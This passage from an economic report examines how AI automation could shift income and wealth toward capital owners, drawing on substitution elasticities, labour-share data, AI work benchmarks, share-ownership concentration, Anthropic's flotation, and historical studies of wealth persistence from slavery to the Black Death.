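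To apply the same reasoning to classes, a model would have to include who owns the machines, what each class earns from them, how much each class saves, wages, taxes, inheritance and how people move between classes. The yard-sale model tracks individual fortunes but leaves out production. Sytsma's model includes production, but it has no individual owners, so combining the two models' results would not meet these requirements.

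Some damping feedback would probably be stronger between classes than between countries. A country may need years to build a chip factory, but a household with savings needs only a few minutes to buy shares in a listed company that owns one. Reinforcing feedback could be stronger too, because a rich class may help write the laws that govern a poor one, whereas a leading country does not usually write the tax laws of a country behind it.

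## Whether capital can replace labour, and who owns and earns from it now

A household gains much from being able to buy shares in a chip factory only if it has money to invest and machines generate a large part of all income. Economists have data on both, but nearly all of it comes from economies that still depend on workers.

### Estimates from economies that need workers

Most studies find an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour below 1, which means that accumulating capital lowers its share of income. Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020), in *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, combined 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and estimated a long-run value between 0.45 and 0.87. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates averaging 0.9. Their own estimate was 0.3 after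 they corrected for flaws in method and for publication bias (the tendency to publish some results more readily than others).

These values imply very different capital shares. Suppose capital earns a third of income and capital per worker then doubles, with no change in technology. The capital share falls to about 31 per cent if the elasticity is 0.87, 18 per cent if it is 0.45 and 9 per cent if it is 0.3.

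Knoblach and colleagues trace most of the disagreement to how researchers treat technological change. If capital accumulates and its share of income stays the same, the elasticity of substitution might be 1, or it might be 0.5, with inventions that make workers more productive offsetting the effect of accumulation. The data look the same in both cases, so researchers have to assume something about technology before they can estimate the elasticity.

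Trammell and Patel add two arguments that labour has been the scarce input. First, if a firm had 100 workers and 1,000 robots that did the same work, making the robots 1 per cent more efficient would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1 per cent more efficient. Inventors should therefore concentrate on the robots, but they have mostly tried to save labour. Second, if machines could already multiply without more workers, each advance in technology could have raised the growth rate permanently, but growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady for centuries.

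This is good evidence against Piketty's account of the past, but we can infer very little from it about an economy in which machines can do every task. An elasticity estimated from past data reflects the machines of that time, all of which needed people. A study of American farms in 1880 could have measured how readily farmers replaced horses with the equipment of the day, but not how readily they would replace them with tractors. In Korinek and Suh's model, capital becomes a perfect substitute for labour once machines can do every task, however low the elasticity was before.

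### The fall in labour's share

Labour's share of American income fell to 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* puts the share at 63.9 per cent at the start of 2000 and 53.7 per cent in the first quarter of 2026.

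A broader measure compares employees' pay and benefits with all income in the economy. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 may become the only year since 1929 in which employees received less than half. The official series, FRED's *Shares of gross domestic income*, puts the 1929 figure at 49.5 per cent. But the series doesn't count self-employed people's earnings as pay, and many more Americans worked for themselves in 1929, often on farms. It therefore understated labour's share by more in 1929 than it does now.

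Investors receive only part of the income that does not go to workers. The think tank ITIF, in *The false panic over workers declining share of income*, points out that the national accounts count as income the rent that homeowners would receive if they let their homes. Rental income rose by 92 per cent between early 2015 and early 2026, while wages and salaries rose by 68 per cent. This objection applies to the broader measure, but much less to the Bureau's figure, which covers businesses and leaves out this notional rent.

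The fall in labour's share is also weak evidence that AI has begun to replace workers, since most of it happened before AI could do much work. Higher prices explain some of the latest drop. *The betrayal behind the data-center backlash* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a Morgan Stanley analysis of the second quarter of 2026, when the profits of non-financial companies jumped by about $401 billion as they raised prices while their costs per unit barely moved. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below 1, capital accumulation alone would have raised labour's share, so something else must have lowered it, such as market power or the automation of particular tasks.

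### How much work AI completes unaided

The Remote Labor Index measures replacement more directly by giving AI systems 240 freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human reviewers compare each result with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The median project took a person 11.5 hours, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026) reports in *AI打工大排行*.

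The best system completed 2.5 per cent of the projects acceptably in October 2025. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led in July 2026 with 16.1 per cent, and its successor reached 41.3 per cent in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 21 per cent in the same comparison, so a rival had passed July's leading score within about four months.

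Scores on other tests look higher because those tests give credit for unfinished work. The research organisation Epoch AI tested models on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models earned 65 per cent of the available marks on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested, including two newer ones, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. An employer may still need a skilled person to find and fix what the models got wrong or left out.

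These tests cover work done at a computer, so even a perfect score would leave nursing, building and most repairs to people. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study done with Upwork, the platform that supplied the index's projects, reports that demand for freelance work is shifting rather than simply shrinking, and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. One would expect this while AI does some tasks and people do the rest. The trend in the index suggests that this period could be short, but it is weaker evidence that the period has already ended.

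### How an early tilt in research could last

Inventors can make machines that replace workers or tools that make workers more valuable. The economist Daron Acemoglu argues that this choice is path-dependent, because each invention makes similar ones easier. A laboratory that has spent ten years on automation has the staff, data and software to do more of it.

His *Directed Technical Change* (2002) sets this feedback against a damping one. Inventors choose between improving a technology used with one input and improving a technology used with another. If the inputs are capital and labour, the reward for improving capital's technology, relative to labour's, is proportional to

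$$\left(\frac{A_K}{A_L}\right)^{\delta-1/\sigma}$$

Here *A<sub>K</sub>* and *A<sub>L</sub>* are the levels the two technologies have reached, and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution. The number *δ*, between 0 and 1, measures how much past research of one kind helps further research of the same kind. The term 1/*σ* represents the damping feedback. As one technology improves, its output becomes more plentiful and the price of that output falls.

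Suppose *δ* is 0.8 and capital's technology is 10 per cent ahead. With an elasticity *σ* of 0.5, the lead lowers the relative reward for extending it by about 11 per cent, so inventors turn to the other technology and the lead shrinks. With an elasticity of 2, the lead raises the reward by about 3 per cent, and inventors extend it. In general, a lead grows only if *δσ* is greater than 1.

Since *δ* cannot exceed 1, measured elasticities are too low for this kind of lock-in. If automation raised the elasticity far enough, an early tilt towards machines could reinforce itself. The tilt would also reduce labour's share, because better machines raise capital's share only when the elasticity is above 1.

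Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo apply the idea to AI in *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (2020). They argue that companies and researchers tend to converge on whichever approach is ahead, even if another would be more productive. For instance, AI could help teachers adapt lessons to each pupil, but developers who have learned to cut labour costs may keep doing that.

Trammell and Patel accept that governments can influence the direction of research but doubt that this could protect wages forever. If machines that fully replace people are possible at some price, and wages keep rising, someone will eventually profit from building them. On this view, an early tilt in research can change only when full automation arrives. The timing could still affect the distribution of wealth, since people without capital could use an extra 20 years of wages to buy some.

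### Who owns and earns what

Income in the United States is already unequal, and wealth is much more so. Barr reports that the highest-earning fifth of households received 52 per cent of all income in 2024 and the lowest-earning fifth 3 per cent. The richest thousandth of households hold 15 per cent of all wealth, at least five times as much as the bottom half. The richest 1 per cent held about 32 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's Distributional Financial Accounts.

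Shares in listed companies are more concentrated still. Trammell and Patel give these figures for 2023:

| Households, ranked by wealth | Part of all publicly traded shares held by households |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Bottom 50% | 1% |

If everyone within each group owned the same amount, the Gini coefficient for share ownership would be 0.90, compared with 0.75 for wealth and 0.42 for income. The 0.90 figure is a minimum, because evening out holdings within a group can only lower the coefficient. Trammell and Patel are reluctant to call it a minimum, but they think the true figure is much higher.

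In newer Morgan Stanley figures reported by Lichtenberg, the top fifth of earners hold 87 per cent of directly owned shares and mutual funds. Their holdings are worth 49.8 trillion dollars, six times what they earn from work in a year. The bottom two fifths hold 1.7 trillion dollars, slightly less than a year's pay. If share prices rose by 10 per cent, the top fifth would gain the equivalent of 60 per cent of their annual pay, and the bottom two fifths about 9 per cent.

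Morgan Stanley also estimates that a household in the top fifth needs its portfolio to rise by 4 per cent to make up for a 1 per cent fall in pay. The estimate makes sense if it concerns spending. A 4 per cent rise would bring the group about 24 times as much as it had lost in pay, but people spend only a few cents of each extra dollar of share wealth. If people in the bottom two fifths spent their gains at the same rate, their portfolios would have to rise by about 25 per cent to offset a 1 per cent fall in pay.

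Shares have also been growing in value faster than other wealth. American household wealth rose by about 21 trillion dollars between early 2024 and early 2026. Directly held shares accounted for half of the increase but only about 30 per cent of total wealth, so their value grew more than twice as fast as the rest. The shareholders and homeowners in the opening example follow the same pattern, but two years of rising share prices do not show that the difference in growth rates will last, and a crash would reverse it.

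### Whether being rich raises returns

The best evidence on returns comes from Norway, where the authorities record what each taxpayer owns. *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth* (Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues, 2020) uses 12 years of these records. People at the 90th percentile of net worth earned returns about 18 percentage points higher than people at the 10th, or 10 points higher after tax.

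Wealth itself may account for much less than 18 points. People near the bottom often owe almost as much as they own, so interest payments pull down their returns. Causation also runs the other way, because people who earn high returns become rich.

Fagereng and colleagues found that returns differ between individuals too, even among people who hold the same kind of asset, and that the same people tend to earn high returns year after year. They attribute this partly to differences in risk and in the size of holdings, and partly to financial knowledge and entrepreneurial talent. Children of parents with high returns also tended to earn higher returns.

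If people earn higher returns because they are wealthy, a small initial lead grows, but if they earn them through talent, a poorer person can overtake a richer one. For example, someone who starts with 10,000 dollars and earns 8 per cent a year would take about 61 years to pass someone who starts with 100,000 dollars and earns 4 per cent, if both reinvest everything.

The Norwegian data show both effects, so we cannot conclude from them alone that richer people will extend their lead or that others will regularly overtake them. But if AI advisers made investment talent irrelevant, poorer people would lose one of the main ways to overtake richer ones.

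### How automation can widen wealth gaps without a head start

Automation can also raise returns for everyone who owns capital. In *Uneven Growth* (2022), Moll, Rachel and Restrepo model an economy in which firms that automate want more capital, and returns have to rise before people will save enough to provide it. Higher returns make fortunes grow faster, while wages may stagnate.

In a simple version without economic growth, everyone earns the same wage and can buy the same investments. Each person's total resources, meaning their assets plus the present value of their future wages, grow by a fraction *γ* a year. Each year a fraction *p* of people lose their fortunes, for instance because an heir squanders the money, and start again with only their wages. In the long run,

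$$\text{capital share}=\frac{\gamma}{p} \qquad\qquad \text{income share of the top fraction } q = q^{\,1-\gamma/p}$$

If fortunes grow by 1 per cent a year and 3 per cent of people lose theirs, a third of income goes to capital. The table shows how inequality rises with that share.

| Capital share | Income share of the top 1% | Gini coefficient for income |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 5% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.33 |
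| 70% | 25% | 0.54 |
| 90% | 63% | 0.82 |

Everyone in this economy has the same access, talent and wage. The richest people are those who have gone longest without losing their fortunes. Inequality is therefore permanent, even though every family's position eventually changes. If 2 per cent of people lose their fortunes each year, a fortune lasts 50 years on average.

The result depends on returns falling when capital becomes plentiful, which keeps *γ* below *p*. If machines could do every task, returns might not fall. If *γ* then exceeded *p*, perhaps because trusts stopped heirs from squandering fortunes, wealth would keep concentrating and never reach a stable distribution.

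Real households differ in how much capital they can hold and what kind. *AI Adoption and Inequality* (2025), an IMF working paper by Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, adapts the model to Britain using a survey of 28,588 workers. About 60 per cent of workers at the 90th percentile of income are in occupations where AI could do a large share of the tasks, compared with 15 per cent at the 10th. But workers in the top tenth own the most wealth, keep more of it in risky, high-return assets, and depend least on wages.

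The researchers compare AI with earlier automation of routine tasks, assuming that both affect the same total amount of work. Their results are changes in the Gini coefficient, in hundredths:

| | Wages | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Automation of routine tasks | +2.05 | +6.89 |
| AI | −1.73 | +7.18 |

AI narrows the wage gap because it displaces highly paid workers, while higher productivity raises the pay of others. It still widens the wealth gap, because the displaced workers also own the capital whose returns rise. If AI also makes highly paid workers more productive, the wage gap narrows less and may not narrow at all.

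In a version of the model where firms choose how much AI to adopt, they adopt more, because replacing expensive workers saves more money. A 15 per cent tax on capital would then lower the wealth Gini by 0.037 but reduce output by about 27 per cent. That loss is very large for a modest tax, partly because the tax discourages firms from adopting AI.

The first wage data from the United States do not clearly support the hopeful half of the forecast. Lichtenberg describes a study by the investment firm Apollo that compared wages in 321 occupations before and after 2023. In the 11 occupations most exposed to AI, real wage growth slowed by 6.7 percentage points relative to the least exposed, with no significant change in employment. The slowdown was 10.7 points for the lowest-paid quarter of workers in these occupations and not significant for the highest-paid quarter. Eleven occupations are too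 few to support a firm conclusion. Exposed jobs also pay about twice as much as unexposed ones, so slower wage growth in them could narrow the overall wage gap even while their lowest-paid workers lose the most.

### What the public could buy from Anthropic

Trammell and Patel claim that ordinary savers miss much of the wealth that AI creates. Anthropic's flotation on 19 November 2026 tests this claim, because it let anyone with a brokerage account buy shares in a leading AI company.

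The company sold 980 million shares at 83 dollars each, raising about 81 billion dollars in the largest flotation on record, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The shares rose 17 per cent on the first day, valuing the company at roughly 1.75 trillion dollars. They fell below the offer price within a week, but by 4 December they stood about 45 per cent above it, according to Fortune, so a small investor who bought at the offer price had earned a large return in two weeks.

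By these figures, the offering covered only about 5 per cent of the company and valued the whole at about 1.5 trillion dollars. Private investors had valued it at 183 billion dollars in September 2025, so its value rose about eightfold in the 14 months before the public could buy shares directly. Each private investor gained somewhat less, because the company issued new shares in that time.

Anthropic's flotation is evidence against the claim that the public is permanently excluded from ownership, but it supports the claim that the public gets to invest late. It also doesn't help people with no savings to invest, which is one reason some writers propose public ownership. Unless buyers of its shares differ greatly from other American shareholders, most of the money households put into the offering will have come from the top fifth.

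A share in Anthropic's profits gives the public almost no say in how the company is run. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure* (Fortune, 2026) describes two bodies that hold most of the control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on almost everything else. If small investors bought every ordinary share, they would receive nearly all the profits, but the founders could still outvote them on most matters.

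The founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stake, and they can do so without giving up that vote. Their gifts would make wealth look more equal in statistics without changing who controls the company. The founders' control ends once the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, though the company's rules allow for amending it.

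## What past upheavals show about the persistence of wealth

Data on share ownership and investment returns cover a few decades at most, which is too short to show whether an advantage lasts. Economic historians have followed families for much longer, through events that suddenly changed who owned what, such as emancipation, a land lottery and revolutions. Most of these studies start with large advantages, not small ones, and all are of economies that needed workers. The studies are most useful for identifying what shrank past advantages, because full automation might remove it.

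### The wealth gap after American slavery

*Wealth of Two Nations* (Derenoncourt et al., 2024) estimates the wealth of white and Black Americans from 1860 to 2020. In 1860, 89 per cent of Black Americans lived in slavery and could legally own nothing. The average white American had 56 times as much wealth as the average Black American. That ratio fell to 23 by 1870, 11 by the early 1920s and 7 by the 1950s, and it is still about 6.

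The abolition of slavery wiped out white wealth held in enslaved people, but that loss explains only 9 of the 33 points by which the ratio of white to Black wealth per person fell in the 1860s. Land prices in the South also collapsed, and Black wealth per person tripled, from about $13 to $39.

The researchers explain the later slowdown with a simple model. Each group's average wealth *W* changes from one year to the next according to

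$$W_{t+1} = (1+q)(W_t + sY_t)$$

where *Y* is income from all sources, *s* is the fraction of it saved and *q* is the rate at which the group's assets rise in price. If both groups have the same *s* and *q*, the logarithm of the white-to-Black wealth ratio changes each year by about

$$s\left(\frac{Y_w}{W_w}-\frac{Y_b}{W_b}\right)$$

In 1870, white Americans had wealth worth 6.6 years of their income, and Black Americans had about one year's worth. If both groups saved 5 per cent of their income, saving would add less than 1 per cent a year to white wealth but nearly 5 per cent to Black wealth, so the ratio of white to Black wealth would fall by about 4 per cent a year. The fall slows as Black wealth grows relative to Black income. Even with equal saving rates and equal capital gains since 1870, the simulated ratio is still 3 in 2020 and 1.4 in 2200, by which time incomes in the model have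 become equal.

The actual ratio is twice the simulated one because conditions were not equal. The model fits the data best if Black Americans' saving rate was on average 1.3 percentage points lower than white Americans', and their capital gains 0.2 points lower. These figures do not measure thrift, because the model has no separate term for theft, bank failures or exclusion from credit. A family that lost its farm to a mob would appear in the model as one that saved less or invested badly.

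The researchers can separate the two influences from 1950 onward, because the data are better. The table shows how much each changed the wealth ratio, in per cent a year.

| Period | Saving | Capital gains | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1980 | −1.82 | +0.10 | −1.72 |
| 1980–2020 | −0.11 | +0.32 | +0.21 |

After 1980, Black incomes stopped catching up with white incomes, and share prices rose much faster than house prices. White households held 18 per cent of their assets in shares and 19 per cent in businesses, compared with 9 and 8 per cent for Black households, who held most of their wealth in housing. In 2019, the ratio of white to Black wealth was 6.6. It would have reached about 8 if only share prices had risen after 1983, and fallen to 5.2 if only house prices had risen. The two groups resemble the shareholders and homeowners in this report's opening example, except that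 white households started much further ahead.

Most of the difference in the kinds of assets white and Black households hold comes from the very rich. Among households outside the wealthiest tenth, housing makes up 58 per cent of white assets and 62 per cent of Black assets. This suggests that being rich leads people to hold faster-growing assets, which can in turn enlarge their lead. This effect has been weak so far. If the trends since 1980 continued, the ratio of white to Black wealth would rise only from 5.6 to 5.8 by 2050.

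### Freed people who received land

The US government never carried out its proposals to give land to freed people in the South, but the Cherokee Nation, in what is now Oklahoma, let its former slaves claim free land. The Nation had joined the Confederacy, and it agreed to these land claims in an 1866 treaty with the United States. Its former slaves also received some starting capital for their farms.

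*Land and Racial Wealth Inequality* (Miller, 2011) compares these families with freed people in the southern states. By 1880 the Cherokee freedmen were wealthier, and the gap between Black and other households was smaller in the Nation than in the South. The Cherokee freedmen's children still had these advantages in 1900. *The Righteous and Reasonable Ambition to Become a Landholder* (Miller, 2020) follows individual families from 1880 to 1900 and again finds less racial inequality in the Nation. A Hoover Institution summary of her work (2022) adds that the two groups had similar wealth and skills in 1860, which makes it less likely that the Cherokee freedmen simply started out better off.

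Turtle Talk's *Cherokee Freedmen, 40 Acres, and a Mule* reports that 60 per cent of Cherokee freedmen had planted peach or apple trees by 1880, compared with 5 per cent of Black landowners in the South. These trees take three to seven years to bear fruit, so people plant them only if they expect to keep the land.

The results do not isolate the effect of land. The Nation had its own government and laws, and its Black citizens may have been safer from violence and fraud. Land might also have achieved less in the South than supporters of "40 acres and a mule" hoped. Derenoncourt and colleagues cite a 1979 model by Stephen DeCanio in which land would eventually have raised Black families' wealth to half the white average at best.

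### Florentine families over six centuries

The longest comparison of families comes from Florence, which conducted an unusually detailed tax census in 1427. *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run* (Barone and Mocetti, 2021) compares that census with the city's tax records for 2011. Barone and Mocetti have no family trees covering the six centuries, so they use surnames. They test whether the estimated earnings and wealth of people with each surname in 1427 predict those of people with the same surname in 2011. The comparison covers about 800 surnames and 52,000 present-day taxpayers.

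In Florence, how rich a family was in 1427 slightly predicts how rich people with the same surname are today. People whose surname was at the 90th percentile of earnings in 1427 now earn about 5 per cent more than people whose surname was at the 10th. The difference in wealth, estimated from real estate income, is 12 per cent.

It is remarkable that any trace is left, but almost all of the advantage has gone. By these estimates, a surname with twice as much wealth as another in 1427 has only about 2 per cent more today. The original gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles must have been at least dozens of times larger than the one that remains. Florence is evidence that large leads can leave traces for centuries but shrink enormously over that time, and nothing in these results suggests that a small lead grew.

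Still, the traces are much larger than modern data would predict. In Florence today, someone whose parents earned 10 per cent more than average can expect to earn about 4.6 per cent more. If each of 20 generations had passed on the same 46 per cent of its advantage, only about two ten-millionths of the original would be left. For 4 per cent to survive, as Barone and Mocetti find for earnings, each generation would have had to pass on about 85 per cent. They find signs that fifteenth-century families passed on much more of their position than families do now. If so, most of the levelling may have happened recently, and they suggest public schools and the welfare state as possible causes.

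Surviving records tend to over-represent persistent families. A family that stayed in one city, kept its name and was still paying tax there after 600 years is unusual. Families that died out or left are missing from the comparison, and slightly less than half of the surnames from 1427 could be matched. Families with matched surnames had earned somewhat more in 1427 than the others, though their wealth was similar.

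To test how much the missing surnames could matter, they added them back and assumed that these families had kept no advantage. The effect on earnings fell by more than half, and the effect on wealth by at least as much. The gap between surnames at the 90th and 10th percentiles would be about 2 per cent for earnings and roughly 5 per cent for wealth. This assumption is deliberately harsh, since some of those who left probably did well elsewhere.

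### Whether such correlations could be chance

Many other persistence studies compare places rather than families. They might find, for instance, that regions where some institution was more common centuries ago are poorer today. *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Kelly 2019) argues that many of these results are much weaker than they look. Neighbouring places resemble each other in climate, soil, language and much else, so 500 districts may contain only as much independent information as a few dozen. Standard tests that treat them as 500 separate cases will then find strong links between unrelated things.

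Kelly tested this on more than two dozen published studies by replacing the historical variable with random numbers that were similar in nearby places. In most cases, the random numbers explained the modern outcome better than the historical variable did. When he instead replaced the modern outcome with random numbers, the historical variable often still appeared to explain them with high statistical significance.

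One reply is that these studies rarely rely on a correlation across a map alone. Some compare neighbouring towns, or places on either side of an old border, to reduce the influence of broad regional patterns. Others use documents to trace how an effect passed from one period to the next. Failing Kelly's test does not prove a result false, since a real influence may vary as smoothly across a map as random noise does. But readers need some other reason to believe a result that fails the test.

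The Florentine result is less vulnerable to this problem because everyone in the data lived in the same city. Barone and Mocetti also ran a similar test, randomly shuffling the surnames of the 2011 taxpayers a million times. Fewer than 1 per cent of the shuffles produced a link as strong as the real one.

Miller's comparison uses family-level data on thousands of people, but it compares only two societies, the Cherokee Nation and the South. This leaves it more open to the objection that something other than land made the difference. Statistics alone cannot rule that out, however many families the comparison includes.

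### Winners of a land lottery

Georgia's 1832 lottery of land taken from the Cherokee was much closer to an experiment. *Shocking Behavior* (Bleakley and Ferrie, 2015) reports that nearly every adult white man in the state took part and that the winners received land worth close to the median wealth of the time. Because winning was random, any later difference between the winners' families and the losers' families should be due to the prize.

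A companion paper, *Up from Poverty?* (2013), examined the men's own wealth in 1850. Winners were still richer on average, mainly because more of them had moved from the middle of the distribution to the top. The poorest winners were about as poor as the poorest losers.

Bleakley and Ferrie found that winners had slightly more children than losers but were no more likely to send them to school. The winners' sons grew up no wealthier, better paid or more literate than the losers' sons, and the winners' grandchildren did no better at school.

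This is strong evidence that a one-time gift of wealth need not produce a dynasty, but weaker evidence about great fortunes. A prize worth the median household's wealth could buy a better farm, but a family could spend or divide it within a generation, and it gave no one access to better investments or political influence.

### Elites that lost their property and recovered

The American Civil War had the opposite effect on slaveholders. Before the war, about half of all wealth in the South was held in enslaved people, though only 21 per cent of white households owned any. Almost none of the owners received compensation after emancipation. *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2019) uses census records to follow white southern families through the war and for two generations afterwards.

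Ager, Boustan and Eriksson compared households that had been equally rich in 1860 but held different assets. One man might have owned more enslaved people, and another more land or a shop. By 1870 the first man had lost more. By 1900, however, his sons had caught up with the second man's sons or even overtaken them, and by 1940 his grandsons were more likely than the second man's to have finished high school and to have office jobs. The published version of the paper (2021) concludes more cautiously that the sons had "almost entirely recovered" and that the grandsons had caught up.

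The researchers doubt that talent or business skill explains the recovery, because the families they compared had been equally rich before the war. Plantation management is also an unlikely explanation, because the sons of small slaveholders recovered too, as did those from counties that did not specialise in cotton. Marriage fits the evidence better, since slaveholders' sons tended to marry into other former slaveholding families that had lost less. These ties may have helped them find partners for new businesses and get office jobs, but the researchers could not isolate the effect of marriage. These families also kept most of their land and helped to write the labour laws that followed.

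The comparison is also narrow, since it matched each family with a similarly rich one, and many of those families lost money too because land prices fell by 60 per cent in the Deep South. So the study shows only that families who lost one kind of property did no worse in the long run than similarly rich families who owned another kind. When the study compared rich southerners with equally rich northerners, the losses did last. About a quarter of the fathers' losses still affected their sons in 1900, and about a tenth affected their grandsons in 1940.

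China's revolutions went further, because they took land as well and attacked its owners' social position. *Persistence despite Revolutions* (Alesina, Seror and colleagues, 2020) found that the revolutions greatly reduced differences between families for a time. Yet the grandchildren of landlords and rich peasants now earn about 16 per cent more than other people and have about 11 per cent more years of schooling. The paper also found evidence that these families had passed on skills and values, and that their kinship networks had survived.

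Derenoncourt and colleagues describe this as the old elite emerging on top again. That is true on average, but the revolutions removed most of the elite's advantage, since a 16 per cent difference in income is small compared with the gap that once separated a landlord from a landless labourer.

An earlier Chinese upheaval, the violent collapse of the Ming dynasty in the seventeenth century, had similar results, according to *People versus Places* (Shiue and Keller, 2025). Elite families kept their status under the new dynasty, while the areas that suffered the most destruction stayed worse off. Families more exposed to the destruction seem to have turned towards careers in the civil service, which required difficult examinations, and to have passed this ambition on to their descendants more strongly. A family's knowledge of how to prepare for the examinations was harder to destroy than its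 house.

### Why windfalls fade while position survives

The lottery winners' sons were no richer as a result, and the slaveholders' sons were no poorer, which suggests that wealth does not simply reproduce itself. Both results make sense if a family's wealth depends mostly on other things, such as its skills, connections and legal standing, because its wealth then tends to return to the level these support.

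Suppose half of any departure from a family's long-run level of wealth (measured in logarithms) disappears each generation. A family that doubled its wealth in a lottery would be 41 per cent richer than otherwise after one generation, 19 per cent richer after two and 9 per cent richer after three. A family that lost half its wealth would recover at the same rate. Both shocks fade, but a family with better skills and connections stays ahead of others.

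This also explains why land seems to have helped the Cherokee freedmen for longer than it helped Georgia's lottery winners. White men in Georgia could already own land, borrow and go to court, so the prize gave them more of what they could already acquire. For people who had just left slavery, a secure right to land may have changed what they could earn and safely save. Derenoncourt and colleagues similarly conclude that a transfer of wealth has lasting effects when it also changes the conditions under which people accumulate it.

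The explanation probably understates how much money matters today. Ager and colleagues cite several recent studies finding that gifts and bequests account for a large part of the similarity between parents' and children's wealth. The lottery and the Civil War are also not exact opposites, because the lottery gave ordinary men a moderate sum, while the war took a great deal from some of the richest people in the country.

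### Britain's "Engels' pause"

These upheavals changed who owned property without greatly changing how people produced things. Britain's Industrial Revolution did change production, so in that respect it is the closest precedent for automation. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen named its early decades after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845.

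| Period | Growth in output per worker | Growth in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

If workers had received 60 per cent of income in 1780, these figures would imply a share of about 46 per cent in 1840 and 54 per cent in 1900. Workers as a class therefore recovered most of what they had lost, but many individual workers did not. Someone who started work at 15 in 1780 would have been 75 when wages began to catch up.

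In Allen's explanation, new technology raised the demand for capital, so profits rose. Owners saved much of these profits and built more factories and machines. Once there was enough capital, wages began to grow with output. On this account, the high profits behind the inequality also funded the investment that eventually reduced it, and this did not depend on the owners' generosity.

Other historians dispute the figures. Allen relied on a wage series by Charles Feinstein, while Gregory Clark has produced one in which real wages rise faster. Nicholas Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, accepts that workers' living standards grew more slowly than output but doubts that owners took a much larger share of income. Workers spent most of their pay on things like food and rent. If these became more expensive relative to the goods workers produced, real wages,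 which measure what pay can buy, could rise little even though labour's share of income stayed the same. Crafts finds that this is roughly what happened, and that slow technological progress limited both wages and output.

Allen argues that industrialisation in Britain caused a long but temporary fall in labour's share of income. Crafts argues that the share hardly fell, which would make Britain a poor example of machines enriching owners at workers' expense. Neither account is evidence that wages would recover after full automation. In Allen's, wages recovered because people were still needed to run the new machines.

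### What full automation would change

The model of the racial wealth gap shows most clearly how the loss of wages could keep wealth gaps from narrowing. The racial gap narrowed because Black Americans' incomes were large compared with their wealth, which was possible only because most of their income came from work. If everyone had lived entirely off capital since 1870, with equal saving rates and equal returns, Black and white Americans' wealth would have grown at the same rate, and the ratio of white to Black wealth would still be 23 to 1.

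The descendants of China's landlords could use education to recover because employers and the state paid educated workers, and the sons of Georgia's lottery losers could catch up by working. Neither route would exist without wages. These cases are therefore weak evidence that today's richest families would recover from a confiscation, or that new windfalls would fade.

In an economy without wages, connections might keep more of their value than skills. They would no longer help anyone find a job, but they could still help people invest in private firms, and marriage could still combine two families' wealth. The slaveholders' sons seem to have benefited from marrying into families that had kept more of their wealth. Such marriages would help just as much without wages, provided that some families in the network still had wealth.

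If nobody were hired, discrimination in hiring would no longer matter, but discrimination in lending, access to investments or the protection of property could do more harm than before, because families would have no wages to fall back on. The experience of the Cherokee freedmen suggests that secure ownership can be worth much more than the land itself, especially if property were the only source of income.

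Differences in returns would then largely determine whether a lead grew. Since 1980, white Americans' assets have gained about 0.32 percentage points more per year than Black Americans' assets. If nothing offset this difference, the ratio of white to Black wealth would double in a little over 200 years. If automation made all returns ten times as high and the difference grew in proportion, the ratio would double in about 22 years.

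## What past transitions show about winners and political power

Wealth can also last because its owners control the rules. Former slaveholders, for instance, helped write the South's new labour laws. If the early winners of a transition can regularly shape the rules in this way, even a windfall that would otherwise fade might become permanent.

### Peasants after the Black Death

Plague killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people between 1346 and 1353, which made the survivors' labour scarce. In England, a law of 1351 ordered workers to accept the old wages. But landlords competed for tenants, peasants moved away or rebelled, and serfdom had almost vanished by 1500. East of the river Elbe, serfdom later grew harsher. In Mecklenburg, now in north-eastern Germany, peasants owed their lord a few days of unpaid work a year in 1500, one day a week by 1550 and three days a week by 1600,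 according to Acemoglu and Robinson's *Why Nations Fail* (2012).

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the plague magnified small differences in institutions. Landlords in eastern Europe were slightly better organised than those in the west, and eastern towns, where a runaway might find work, were smaller. Suppose a serf who escapes doubles his income, while one who is caught loses half of it. Running away then raises his expected income if the chance of capture is below two thirds, so serfs would leave where lords catch 60 per cent of runaways but stay where they catch 70 per cent. Before the plague, when nobody offered better pay, serfs would have stayed in both places.

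The historian Robert Brenner had used the same comparison in 1976 to argue that a shortage of people could not explain the outcome, since it had opposite results in east and west. He pointed instead to how well peasants could act together. Villages in western Germany had managed common fields, chosen their own officials and resisted their lords for generations, while many eastern villages were newer settlements that lords had planned. He also compared England, where peasants won their freedom but mostly failed to secure the land, with France, where they kept much more of it.

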